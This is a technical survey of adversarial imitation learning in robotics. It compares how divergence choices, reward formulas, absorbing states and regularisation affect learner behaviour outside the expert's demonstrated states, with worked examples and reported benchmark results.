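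Jensen-Shannon continues to give the mixed policy the lower value until its crash rate reaches 50 per cent, when the two policies tie at 0.432. They tie at the same crash rate under every symmetric f-divergence, meaning one that doesn't change when expert and learner swap places. Changing the classifier's loss would therefore not move the tie if the divergence stayed symmetric. At a 50 per cent crash rate, the mixed policy takes each safe route with probability 0.25, half as often as the expert. These two shortfalls together add as much to the divergence as the left-only policy's excess on the left, where it goes twice as often as the expert. Crashing half the time then adds as much as missing the right-hand route, which the expert takes half the time.

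Ke and colleagues tested the effect in a similar problem with one state and three actions. The expert takes action a half the time, action b the other half, and never action c. The learner can choose among three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that takes a and b with probability 0.28 each and c with probability 0.44. They calculated the exact divergence of each policy. Reverse KL was lowest for the policies that always take a or always take b, while forward KL and Jensen-Shannon were lowest for the mixture.

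The Jensen-Shannon values were fairly close, at 0.368 for the mixture and 0.432 for the single-action policies. The result would have reversed if the mixture had taken c more than half the time. Ke and colleagues also varied the probabilities and found that Jensen-Shannon lay between the two KL divergences. They therefore allow that it may produce either behaviour, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point of training, although in their summary they group it with forward KL as mode-covering.

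A second test used a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the centre. The expert went around it on either side, and the environment added noise of 0.14 to the learner's control and 0.15 to its movements. The policy with the lowest reverse KL divergence kept to one side. The policies with the lowest forward KL divergence and the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence went between the two routes. Ke and colleagues found the same pattern on both problems when they trained policies by gradient steps instead of checking every candidate.

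These small problems isolate the effect of the divergence well, because an exhaustive search rules out training failures. They also give the learner no safe way to do what the expert does. If the learner could have used a policy that chose a and b with probability 0.5 each, that policy would have had a divergence of zero under all three measures.

### Whether GAIL covers or seeks modes

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, seem to disagree with Ke and colleagues. They class GAIL among the methods that are more mode-seeking than behavioural cloning, and suggest this as one possible reason for its advantage. The two accounts are compatible because Jensen-Shannon is more mode-seeking than forward KL, which cloning minimises, but more mode-covering than reverse KL, the divergence Ke and colleagues compare it with. The worked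 example fits both descriptions, since the left-only policy has an infinite forward KL but a finite Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is still higher than the mixed policy's.

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods beat cloning when demonstrations are few. One possible explanation was the direction of the divergence. The other was that cloning compares only the actions taken in the expert's states, while adversarial methods also compare how often each policy visits each state. To separate the two, they built FAIRL, which minimises forward KL, as cloning does, but between whole occupancy measures. They compared it with AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which they derive as the reverse-KL counterpart. The expert for each task was a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows average total rewards from three training runs with four demonstrations.

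| Task | Cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Both adversarial methods far outperformed cloning, and neither was consistently better than the other. Ghasemipour and colleagues add that enough tuning could make either one beat the other. They conclude that comparing state visits explains the advantage over cloning, and that their results neither support nor refute the idea that mode-seeking helps.

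FAIRL succeeds even though forward KL has f(0) = 0. A robot that falls over stops visiting the states in which the expert walks, and forward KL penalises that loss of coverage heavily. It gives much less protection against a brief excursion that leaves the rest of the episode unchanged. A grazing collision that takes up one step in a thousand raises the divergence by only about 0.001.

The walking tests of Ke and colleagues don't settle the matter either. They too used single-mode experts from reinforcement learning, so the learner had no separate modes to average. Reverse KL gave higher rewards than GAIL on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah and similar ones on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker. Both algorithms had been getting stuck during training, so Ke and colleagues mixed the task's true reward into the training signal with a weight of 0.2. This gave the learners information that an imitator normally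 lacks, including about states missing from the demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues did not run GAIL in their comparison and classified it from its formula alone. Neither group measured crashes on a control task with a multimodal expert, as in the obstacle example.

### Learning the divergence

*f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) learns f with a third neural network, alongside the policy and the discriminator, instead of choosing it in advance. The network represents the convex conjugate of f. Its structure guarantees convexity, and a small shift after each update keeps f(1) at zero. The network is trained to maximize the divergence between learner and expert, on the reasoning that a larger measured difference gives the learner more to correct.

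Strictly speaking, this maximum doesn't exist, because if f is a valid choice then so is 1,000 times f, and any mismatch can be made arbitrarily large. The learned divergence therefore depends on the network's size and on how much the network changes between policy updates. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned divergence was similar for similar tasks and varied little with the number of demonstrations.

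They compared the method with cloning, GAIL, AIRL and RKL-VIM, the reverse-KL algorithm of Ke and colleagues. These are average total rewards for the smallest datasets in four of their six tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | RKL-VIM | f-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,501 | 2,211 | 4,047 | 2,276 | 3,194 | 4,481 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,593 | 3,129 | 1,413 | 2,328 | 1,200 | 2,996 |
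| Walker | 4 | 5,657 | 848 | 2,728 | 1,327 | 3,577 | 4,448 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 10,400 | 5,391 | 7,268 | 7,034 | 5,772 | 9,180 |

f-GAIL did best on three of the four. The text claims that it beat every baseline on every task, but cloning scored higher on Hopper with four demonstrations, and there are a few narrower exceptions at other dataset sizes.

Zhang and colleagues treat both AIRL and RKL-VIM as minimising reverse KL, yet one scored 2.7 times as high as the other on Walker, and the order reversed on Hopper. GAIL's Hopper score of 1,413 is also far below the 3,614 that Ho and Ermon reported with the same number of demonstrations and a similar expert. Differences this large between implementations make it hard to attribute any particular score to the choice of divergence.

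AIRL may not belong under reverse KL. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) conclude in *f-IRL* that the original AIRL does not minimise reverse KL between occupancy measures. The derivation by Ghasemipour and colleagues assumes an ordinary classifier, but AIRL's discriminator has a special form containing the policy's own action probabilities. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) link AIRL to reverse KL through a different derivation, in which it repeatedly tightens and optimises a bound on that divergence. An algorithm's name alone is therefore a poor guide to how it treats states outside the expert's support.

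Image generation offers a more controlled comparison. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same system with six divergences on a standard set of small images. Precision measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the system reproduces. Reverse KL had the highest precision, 82.4 against 80.6 to 80.7 for the others, and the lowest recall, 69.8 against 70.6 to 71.4. Theory predicts the direction of both differences, but precision improved by less than two points even though the penalty is infinite in theory.

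### Why the infinite penalty is finite in practice

An algorithm cannot train on an infinite loss. An infinite loss also couldn't rank bell-curve policies. Each gives every steering angle some probability, so its reverse KL from a driver who never steers straight ahead would be infinite wherever the curve was centred. Training therefore needs a softer, finite penalty, and the form of that penalty determines what the learner does.

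In the comparison by Ni and colleagues, the discriminator for the reverse-KL baseline estimates the logarithm of p/q, and they clip its output to the range from −10 to 10. The expert's probability is therefore never treated as less than about 1/22,000 of the learner's. Time outside the expert's support adds at most 10 per unit to the divergence, so spending 1 per cent of the time there adds at most 0.1. In the obstacle example, the clipped divergence is 0.905 for the mixed policy with 10 per cent crashes, which is worse than the left-only policy's 0.693. With 1 per cent crashes, the mixed policy's divergence falls to 0.090, far better than the left-only policy's. The two policies break even at a crash rate of about 7.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under Jensen-Shannon. Clipped reverse KL is thus much stricter about crashes, but below 7.7 per cent it still favours the mixed policy,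 which covers both routes but sometimes crashes.

*MaD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to match a target distribution, smooths the target instead, so that no outcome has probability zero. If every outcome has probability at least 0.001, the penalty per unit of the learner's time is at most log 1,000, or about 6.9. Ke and colleagues suggest adding random noise to both the expert's and the learner's data, which has a similar effect.

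Sampling weakens the penalty further. The discriminator penalizes the learner for leaving the support only when a visit appears in its training data. On most of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 state-action pairs per iteration. A pair that accounts for one in ten thousand of the learner's visits would be absent from about 82 per cent of such batches, if visits were independent. Arenz and Neumann note that the ratio of the two distributions is especially hard to estimate in regions that the learner or the expert doesn't encounter. Reverse KL is particularly difficult to estimate because, as Ke and colleagues observe, the function its estimator has to learn is unbounded, so a correct estimate may need an exponentially large number of samples.

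The estimate is easier when the expert can answer questions. Reverse KL between whole trajectories equals the number of steps times the reverse KL between the two policies' actions, averaged over the states the learner visits. The learner then needs only the ratio of two action probabilities in each of those states. Ke and colleagues prove a bound for one algorithm of this kind that includes the estimation error multiplied by 1 + 1/c, where c is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action in any state. If c is 0.001, the multiplier is 1,001. If the expert would never steer into the obstacle, c is zero and the proof gives no guarantee, even though a strict penalty would be most useful with such an expert.

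One direction of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence sums (q − p)² / p over all pairs, so it too is infinite if the learner visits a pair the expert never does. It also grows much faster than reverse KL as the expert's probability shrinks. If the learner spends 1% of its time on a pair where the expert spends a millionth, that pair contributes about 100 to χ² and only 0.09 to reverse KL. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), researchers have explored χ² divergences mainly outside adversarial training, in algorithms such as IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn learns one function that estimates the future value of each action and encodes both a reward and a policy, with no separate discriminator.

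A successor, LS-IQ, measures the χ² divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner. The mixture gives positive probability to every state the learner visits, which keeps the divergence finite. If the learner spends 1 per cent of its time outside the expert's support, the divergence is at least 0.005, close to the Jensen-Shannon figure. The divergence is also symmetric, so the break-even crash rate in the obstacle example is again 50 per cent.

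### When the recordings show only one side

These comparisons assume the expert's true occupancy measure is known. Three recorded drives have a one-in-four chance of all passing the obstacle on the same side. If that side is the left, the empirical occupancy is zero both for passing on the right and for hitting the obstacle. An f-divergence depends only on the ratio p/q, which is zero in both cases, so a learner that goes right half the time has the same divergence as one that crashes half the time.

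This confusion affects reverse KL most, because reverse KL makes the penalty infinite. In the example of the robot on the ledge, every possible policy sometimes reaches the edge or steps inward, and the recording contains neither. Every policy, including the expert's own, therefore has an infinite reverse KL from the recording, so the divergence cannot distinguish the expert from a robot that walks off the edge.

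Clipping restores an order among the policies. With a limit of 10, the divergence from this recording falls as the learner spends more time going straight in the middle, and the expert's policy is again the best, as it was under Jensen-Shannon. Clipping weakens reverse KL's protection against real hazards, but it also makes reverse KL usable with incomplete data. No limit can separate dangerous states from those merely missing from the data, because the recordings look the same in both cases. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample cannot reveal the expert's support without further assumptions. They suggest using other knowledge, for example by checking in the data that the expert avoids obstacles and then adding a penalty for hitting them.

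### Distance from the data

The Wasserstein distance uses information that f-divergences ignore, namely how far apart states are. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of 0.1 over a distance of 2 counts as 0.2. Ni and colleagues show how their method extends to it. In place of a classifier, a critic function D assigns a number to each state, and the distance is

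max over D of: E_E[ D(s) ] − E_π[ D(s) ]

where E_E and E_π average over the expert's and the learner's states, and D may not change faster than the distance between states. Xiao and colleagues applied the Wasserstein distance to adversarial imitation in 2019.

The Wasserstein distance has a clear advantage when states are continuous. If the learner's positions never coincide with the expert's, the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of 1.386 whether the learner is a millimetre or a kilometre away. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the learner approaches, so training has a direction to follow. Ke and colleagues add that distances of this type can be measured from samples, whereas their f-divergence estimates are only lower bounds.

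But an unvisited state close to the data adds little to the distance, and the obstacle lies between the two safe routes. Suppose each route passes one metre from its centre. The mixed policy with 10 per cent crashes then has a distance of 0.1 from the expert, because a tenth of its probability has to move one metre. The left-only policy has a distance of 1, because half of its probability has to move two metres, from the left-hand route to the right. A policy that always hits the obstacle also has a distance of 1, because all of its probability has to move one metre. By this measure, always passing safely on the left is no better than always crashing, and a policy that crashed 99 per cent of the time and split the remaining runs equally between the two sides would be slightly better than either.

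The problem is worse when all three recordings pass on the left. A safe pass on the right is then two metres from the data and a crash is one metre from it, so the safe pass receives twice the penalty. An engineer could redefine the distance so that the obstacle counts as far from both routes, but this requires knowing in advance that the space between them is dangerous, which can't be learned from the demonstrations alone.

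## Hopper and other simulated robots: the learned reward where there is no data

A divergence compares whole occupancy measures, but reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise a sum of per-step rewards, each computed from the discriminator's output for one state and one action. Several formulas turn this output into a reward, and they differ most in states the expert never visits. The differences are easy to see in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, because its episodes end when it falls.

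### Three rewards outside the expert's support

Suppose the expert visits a state-action pair with probability p and the learner visits it with probability q. The pair contributes q log D + p log(1 − D) to the discriminator's objective. The slope with respect to D, q/D − p/(1 − D), is zero at D = q/(p + q), the ideal value used in the ledge example. Three common rewards are −log D, which is Ho and Ermon's cost with the sign reversed, log(1 − D), and the AIRL reward, log(1 − D) − log D, which equals log(p/q) at the ideal D. Many later papers use D for the probability of "expert", so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.

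| p/q | Ideal D | −log D | log(1 − D) | log(1 − D) − log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 | −4.61 |
| 0 (outside the expert's support) | 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

All three rewards are lowest outside the support, but −log D never falls below zero, while the other two have no lower limit. FAIRL's reward, −(p/q) log(p/q), is also zero outside the support, but it is very negative where the expert goes much more often than the learner. Where the expert goes ten times as often, for example, the reward is about −23. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* suggests that this is probably why FAIRL did poorly on both sets of test tasks.

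### Staying alive and ending early

When an episode ends, the rewards stop, which has the same effect as a reward of zero at every later step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this implicit zero can matter more than anything the discriminator has learned.

In their example, the expert goes from state A to state B and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again, and then to the goal. The step from A to B makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so D is 1/2 and the reward −log D is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the learner's, so D is 1/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never takes the step back to A, so its reward is zero. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the learner's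 has a return of 2.44. The learner's return is higher because the step back carries no penalty and lets it collect the reward for going from A to B again.

Always-negative rewards have the opposite effect. Suppose a learner on Hopper already hops exactly like an expert that never falls. Then D is 1/2, log(1 − D) is −0.69 at every step, and the discounted total is about −69. A fall takes the robot through states outside the expert's support. The ideal reward there is minus infinity, but a real network outputs a finite value. If the fall takes five steps at −10 each and then ends the episode, the total is about −49, so falling over scores better than perfect imitation.

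The AIRL reward can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Learners therefore often end episodes early to avoid further penalties.

The problem comes from the implicit reward of zero after an episode ends, not from the divergences themselves. In the theory, the occupancy measure includes the time after the episode ends, just as it included the robot's time on the ground below the ledge. A fallen Hopper is in an absorbing state outside the expert's support. The ideal −log D there is zero, so the implicit zero is correct for that reward. The ideal log(1 − D) is minus infinity, so the implicit zero replaces the worst possible reward with the best. On a task that ends in success, the implicit zero is wrong for −log D too, because the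 expert reaches the final state and staying there should earn about 0.69 per step.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) adds the absorbing state to the data explicitly. Each state gets an extra coordinate, which is 1 after the end of an episode and 0 before it, and the discriminator learns a reward for the absorbing state as for any other. In the example with the loop, the expert's route then has a value of 70.0 under the ideal discriminator and the loop has a value of 69.0, so going round again is no longer better than following the expert's route.

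Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated the survival bias by training a policy on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state and action. The policy therefore earned the same positive reward for each step it stayed upright. It reached a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and better than cloning, without using any demonstrations. Part of GAIL's success on Hopper may therefore come from the form of its reward. Survival bias cannot explain why GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

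The bias badly hurt learning on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the −log D reward and no absorbing states, the learner failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. DAC learned the tasks quickly from the same kind of data.

DAC also needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as earlier methods. It stores and reuses past experience, so its discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far. Correcting for this would require weights that are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well without them.

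Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed the bias on a much larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying more than 50 design choices. In five of the tasks, episodes end early if the robot falls or drops an object. On these tasks, −log D did much better than the other rewards, but this advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added.

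With absorbing states in place, the best reward depended on who had given the demonstrations. The AIRL reward did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained policy, with log(1 − D) close behind. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, −log D did best. The human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, but the learner had to act for 200 steps, so it may have been impossible to match their states exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a reward with a finite penalty for mismatches works better in this case. Although there were only two such tasks, they suggest that the strictest penalties for unfamiliar states may work worst with human demonstrators, who are the most likely kind outside the laboratory.

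### Extrapolating beyond the samples

The values in the table are for a discriminator D that is ideal everywhere. A real discriminator is a network fitted to samples, so it has to extrapolate to any state that neither the expert nor the learner has visited.

Suppose Hopper's lean is the only part of its posture that matters. The expert's lean follows a bell curve p centred on 0 degrees, and the learner's follows a bell curve q centred on 2 degrees forwards, both with a standard deviation of 1 degree. For a forward lean of x degrees, the logarithm of p/q is 2 − 2x, which even a very simple classifier can learn.

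| Lean | AIRL reward |
|---|---|
| 5 degrees forwards | −8 |
| 2 degrees forwards (the learner's average) | −2 |
| Upright (the expert's average) | 2 |
| 20 degrees backwards | 42 |

The reward correctly directs the learner from 2 degrees towards upright, but it keeps rising past upright. The highest value in the table goes to a robot that is falling backwards, a posture that neither the expert nor the learner is likely to have adopted. The other two rewards also rise all the way. The formula is correct, because under these curves a backward lean is far more probable for the expert than for the learner. But both probabilities are tiny, which can't be seen from their ratio.

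During training, the error can correct itself, but only after the learner has made it. If the learner starts leaning backwards, its new states enter the discriminator's data and their reward falls. The correction can also overshoot, which is one way training can oscillate.

Near convergence, the discriminator receives few corrections outside the expert's support. If the learner matches the expert, neither provides samples there, and the ideal D becomes 0/0. The network's output in those states is left over from earlier training and can drift as the weights continue to change. Storing the learner's past experience helps because its old falls stay in the training data. Orsini and colleagues found it best to draw the learner's samples for the discriminator from as large a store as possible, but no store contains states the learner has never entered.

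*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GAIL and other methods with starting and goal positions that varied more widely than in the demonstrations. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, GAIL's success rate fell from about 91 per cent to nearly 50 per cent with only slightly more variation. On a task in which an arm picks up an object, its success rate fell to zero as the variation grew. Wan and colleagues describe the weakest methods on this task as failing to learn anything, which suggests that the learners also trained under the wider variation. If so, practice in the new states did not help because the reward there was poor.

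Their own method combines the learned reward with a second signal. A generative model trained on the demonstrations suggests an action in each state the learner visits, much as the expert does in DAgger, and the method penalises the learner for departing from it. The method's success rate on the picking task hardly fell as the variation grew, and removing either signal made it perform worse. But unlike DAgger's expert, the model has no information beyond the demonstrations, so its suggestions in unfamiliar states are also extrapolations.

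### Smoothing the discriminator

A gradient penalty is often used to discourage the discriminator's output from changing too quickly between similar inputs. The usual version picks random points on straight lines between the expert's samples and the learner's, and penalises the network wherever its slope differs from 1. In the leaning example, nearly all such points lie between about −3 and 5 degrees. A flexible network could satisfy the penalty on that interval and still give any output at 20 degrees backwards.

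Spectral normalisation limits the network's weights directly, so it restricts the slope everywhere. This makes extreme values less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the reward changes in the right direction. If a limit halved the slope in the example, the reward at 20 degrees backwards would drop from 42 to 21 and still be the highest in the table.

Orsini and colleagues compared seven such restraints, called regularisation methods. Spectral normalisation did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. Regularisation made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, but it mattered on Humanoid and the robot-hand tasks. Without regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than for the policy, and the researchers suspect slow learning has a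 similar smoothing effect. All these scores are average rewards over training, so, like the 2016 scores, they provide little information about rarely visited states.

The reward can also grow too large where the expert goes far more often than the learner, because −log D has no upper limit. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) traced many failed runs to these large rewards. With deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, more than 36 per cent of runs diverged. Runs with random policies all converged, but about ten times more slowly. To prevent divergence, they clip the reward at a maximum. Orsini and colleagues saw only small gains from clipping −log D, although clipping FAIRL's reward helped considerably.

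### Pulling the discriminator towards one half

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) asked whether training that reached its intended end point, where the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2, would stay there. They describe training with two differential equations, one for D and one for the policy. D changes at the rate q/D − p/(1 − D), the slope from the derivation of the ideal discriminator. This rate is zero at the end point, but the policy's isn't, because the entropy term keeps pushing the policy towards more random actions. Training would therefore drift away even from a perfect match. The drift disappears when the entropy weight is zero, as in most of the 2016 experiments, but Luo and colleagues want to keep the entropy term because it encourages exploration and prevents overfitting.

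Luo and colleagues borrow a solution from control theory, adding terms that pull the discriminator D towards 1/2 and the policy towards the expert's. They prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to the intended end point, but only for a simplified problem that lasts one step. The policy term also requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find out. The practical algorithm, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator term, subtracting (k/2)(D − 1/2)² from the discriminator's objective, where k sets the strength of the pull. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one step.

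C-GAIL nevertheless worked well. On Ant, it scored an average of 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert and 2,087 for ordinary GAIL. The standard deviation fell from 187 to 21. Adding the same term to DAC made training on Hopper converge five times faster. By the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's was less than half as large as without it on all five tasks.

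A strong pull on D towards 1/2 also reduces how much reward the learner loses by leaving the expert's support. Outside that support, the discriminator maximises log D − (k/2)(D − 1/2)². For k up to 2, the best D is still 1, so the ideal rewards don't change. For k = 10, the largest value that Luo and colleagues tried, the best D is only 0.65. The AIRL reward is then −0.63 instead of minus infinity, and −log D is 0.43 instead of zero, so the learner still earns more reward in the expert's states, but by a much smaller margin.

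### Fixed rewards that keep the learner near the data

Some researchers replace the competition between policy and discriminator with a fixed reward, calculated from the demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Random Expert Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on the expert's data. The trained network is accurate on state-action pairs like the expert's and usually inaccurate elsewhere, so the method gives a high reward where the error is small. Disagreement-regularised imitation trains several clones of the expert and penalises the learner in states where the clones choose different actions.

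A perfect support-based reward would be 1 inside the expert's support and 0 outside, so the best policy would stay inside the support whenever possible. Disagreement-regularised imitation also has a bound on the imitation gap that grows linearly with the horizon, but the bound is useful only if the clones disagree in the unfamiliar states the learner might enter. If they all extrapolate in the same wrong way, the penalty in those states is zero.

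Kim, Jindal and colleagues object in *Imitation with Neural Density Models* that fixed rewards of this kind do not guarantee that the learner will recover the expert's policy. Orsini and colleagues note that human demonstrators sometimes pause to think before they act. Pausing is therefore inside the expert's support, so a learner that pauses forever earns the maximum reward at every step without doing the task.

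Supporters of these methods can argue that a fixed reward avoids the instability of adversarial training. Disagreement-regularised imitation also keeps cloning the expert's actions while it minimises disagreement, which discourages pausing. And if safety is the only concern, a learner that stays in states the expert found safe may not need to visit them in the same proportions as the expert. This last argument holds only if the learner can stay within the recorded states, which the robot on the ledge could not do when its recording contained no slip.

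Kim and colleagues estimate how often the expert visits each state-action pair, not just whether the expert visits it. Their reward is log p, where p is the estimated density, and they add a bonus for the entropy of the learner's occupancy measure. Without the bonus, the reward can favour a policy that differs from the expert's. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left 60 per cent of the time and on the right 40 per cent, always going left scores an average log p of −0.51, while copying the expert's proportions scores −0.67. The entropy bonus adds 0.67 to the second policy's score and nothing to the first's, so copying the expert scores higher, at 0 against −0.51. With an exact density, the sum of the two terms is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, and maximising it would recover the expert's policy.

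The algorithm falls short of this. The entropy of an occupancy measure is difficult to calculate, so Kim and colleagues maximise a lower bound, which they describe as loose. Their proof also assumes that the environment has no randomness and that different actions always lead to different next states. The density is also estimated from only a few demonstrations in many dimensions, so log p far from the data again depends on extrapolation. Fixing the reward in advance ends the oscillation, but the learner's mistakes can't then be used to correct it.

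### Using the discriminator to judge safety

*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses a discriminator to estimate whether a state is safe. The discriminator estimates the probability φ that the state comes from a set of 40 human demonstrations, which never break the safety rules. The learner isn't given the rules themselves, but it does receive the task's true reward, so it isn't purely imitating. Where φ is high, it trains mainly on the task reward, and where φ is low, mainly on the penalty log φ. The algorithm, SafeQIL, also limits the value of an unfamiliar state using the value of a similar demonstrated one, so that a large task reward is less likely to lead the learner into unfamiliar states.

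They tested it on four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks that count safety violations as a cost. The comparison includes a GAIL-style learner without the task reward and a learner with only the task reward and no safety signal.

| Task | SafeQIL | GAIL-style | Task reward only | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 34 | 45 | 49 | 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 29 | 34 | 392 | 0 |
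| Press buttons | 70 | 98 | 299 | 0 |
| Push an object | 57 | 88 | 245 | 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than the GAIL-style learner on every task, but each figure averages only three training runs. On the button task, the standard deviations were 73 and 82, larger than the difference between the two average costs. VICRL, which tries to infer the safety rules, had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but its task reward fell sharply on two of them. SafeQIL earned less reward than the human on three tasks, including the button and push tasks, where its reward was negative. No learner came close to the human's record of zero violations.

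Removing the limit on values, or setting it without regard to similarity, slightly lowered the average cost on the goal task, from 34 to 29 and 30 respectively. But costs varied much more between runs, so the limit seems to have made SafeQIL more consistent rather than safer on average.

The approach equates unsafe states with states missing from the demonstrations. The discriminator is trained on the learner's own states as examples of "not demonstrated", whether or not anything bad happened in them. If the learner visited each state as often as the human did, the ideal φ would be 1/2 even in safe states, and half the weight would still fall on the penalty. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar states get lower values than demonstrated ones if the safety judgement is a strict yes or no, but note that this can fail when the judgement is a probability, as it is in their algorithm.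 They also warn that the discriminator may be badly calibrated far from the demonstrations, which can make the learner too cautious in some unfamiliar states and not cautious enough in others.

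## A decision problem with a trap: choosing actions in states missing from the data

A learner trained by behavioural cloning can only guess in a state missing from the recordings. A learner that matches occupancy measures can sometimes do better, as the robot on the ledge did even though its one recording never showed the edge. Xu and colleagues proved that, in one class of problems, such a learner takes the expert's action in almost every state missing from the data, even with a single demonstration.

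Their proof covers TV-AIL, a relative of GAIL that uses total variation instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Episodes last H steps and the policy may change from step to step, so each step h has its own occupancy measure d_h(s, a), the probability of being in state s and taking action a at that step. The learner minimises

L(π) = Σₕ Σₛ,ₐ | d_h(s, a) − d̂_h(s, a) |

where d̂_h(s, a) is the share of demonstrations that contain the pair at step h. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can calculate d_h for any policy. Without that knowledge, it would have to estimate d_h by acting in the environment.

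### Good states and a trap

Every state in these problems is either good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a randomly chosen good state, with every good state possible. Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state. Bad states earn nothing and lead only to bad states, so after a single mistake the agent earns no reward for the rest of the episode.

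Xu and colleagues based this class on simulated walking robots, which fall over, and on video games such as Pong and Breakout. The model is harsher than most real tasks, since a hopping robot can often recover from a clumsy movement. Even the ledge is outside the class, because a robot that steps into the recess can come back.

The smallest example has two good states, A and B, and a trap. An episode lasts two steps and starts in A or B with equal probability. The expert's action leads to A or B, again with equal probability, and the only other action leads to the trap. The learner has two demonstrations, one from A to A and one from A to B, so it has none that starts in B.

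Cloning copies the expert everywhere except in B at step 1, where it chooses between the two actions with equal probability. The second demonstration shows the expert's action in B, but at step 2, and cloning here fits each step separately. The cloned policy starts in B half the time and chooses wrongly in half of those cases. It therefore loses both rewards with probability 0.25, so its imitation gap is 0.5 out of 2.

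Suppose the matching learner copies the expert wherever the data shows the expert's action, and let β be the probability that it takes the expert's action in B at step 1. In the data, the expert is always in A at step 1, but the learner starts there only half the time, which adds 0.5 to the loss. The other half of the time it starts in B, where there is no data, and this adds another 0.5 regardless of how often it takes each of the two actions. The loss at step 1 is therefore 1 for every β.

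At step 2, the learner is in the trap with probability 0.5(1 − β), and in A and B with probability 0.25(1 + β) each. The data has probability 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for the trap. The loss at this step is

0.5(1 − β) + 2 × [0.5 − 0.25(1 + β)] = 1 − β

and the total is 2 − β, which is smallest when β = 1.

| Probability of the expert's action in B (β) | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 2 | Total loss | Imitation gap |
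|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 (as in cloning) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matching learner makes no mistakes, but its loss never falls below 1 because both demonstrations happened to start in A, which no policy can change.

### Why a wrong action shows up later

The general proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, Xu and colleagues separate the current mismatch from the mismatch at later steps. For the current mismatch alone, the expert's action is always among the best choices, but other actions may tie with it, as they did in B. The later steps break the tie, because a wrong action moves probability from the good states, which contain all the data, to the bad states.

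Suppose a mistake moves a probability of δ into the trap, which adds δ to the mismatch there. If that probability would otherwise have gone to a good state that the learner visits less often than the demonstrator did in the data, the shortfall at that state also grows by δ. If it would have gone to a good state that the learner already visits too often, the excess there shrinks by δ, which cancels the δ added at the trap. The loss at a later step therefore rises by 2δ multiplied by the share of that probability that would have gone to states with a shortfall.

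This is why the expert's action must give every good state some chance of coming next. At least one good state always has a shortfall, and the mistake removes some of the probability that would have gone there, so it always raises the loss.

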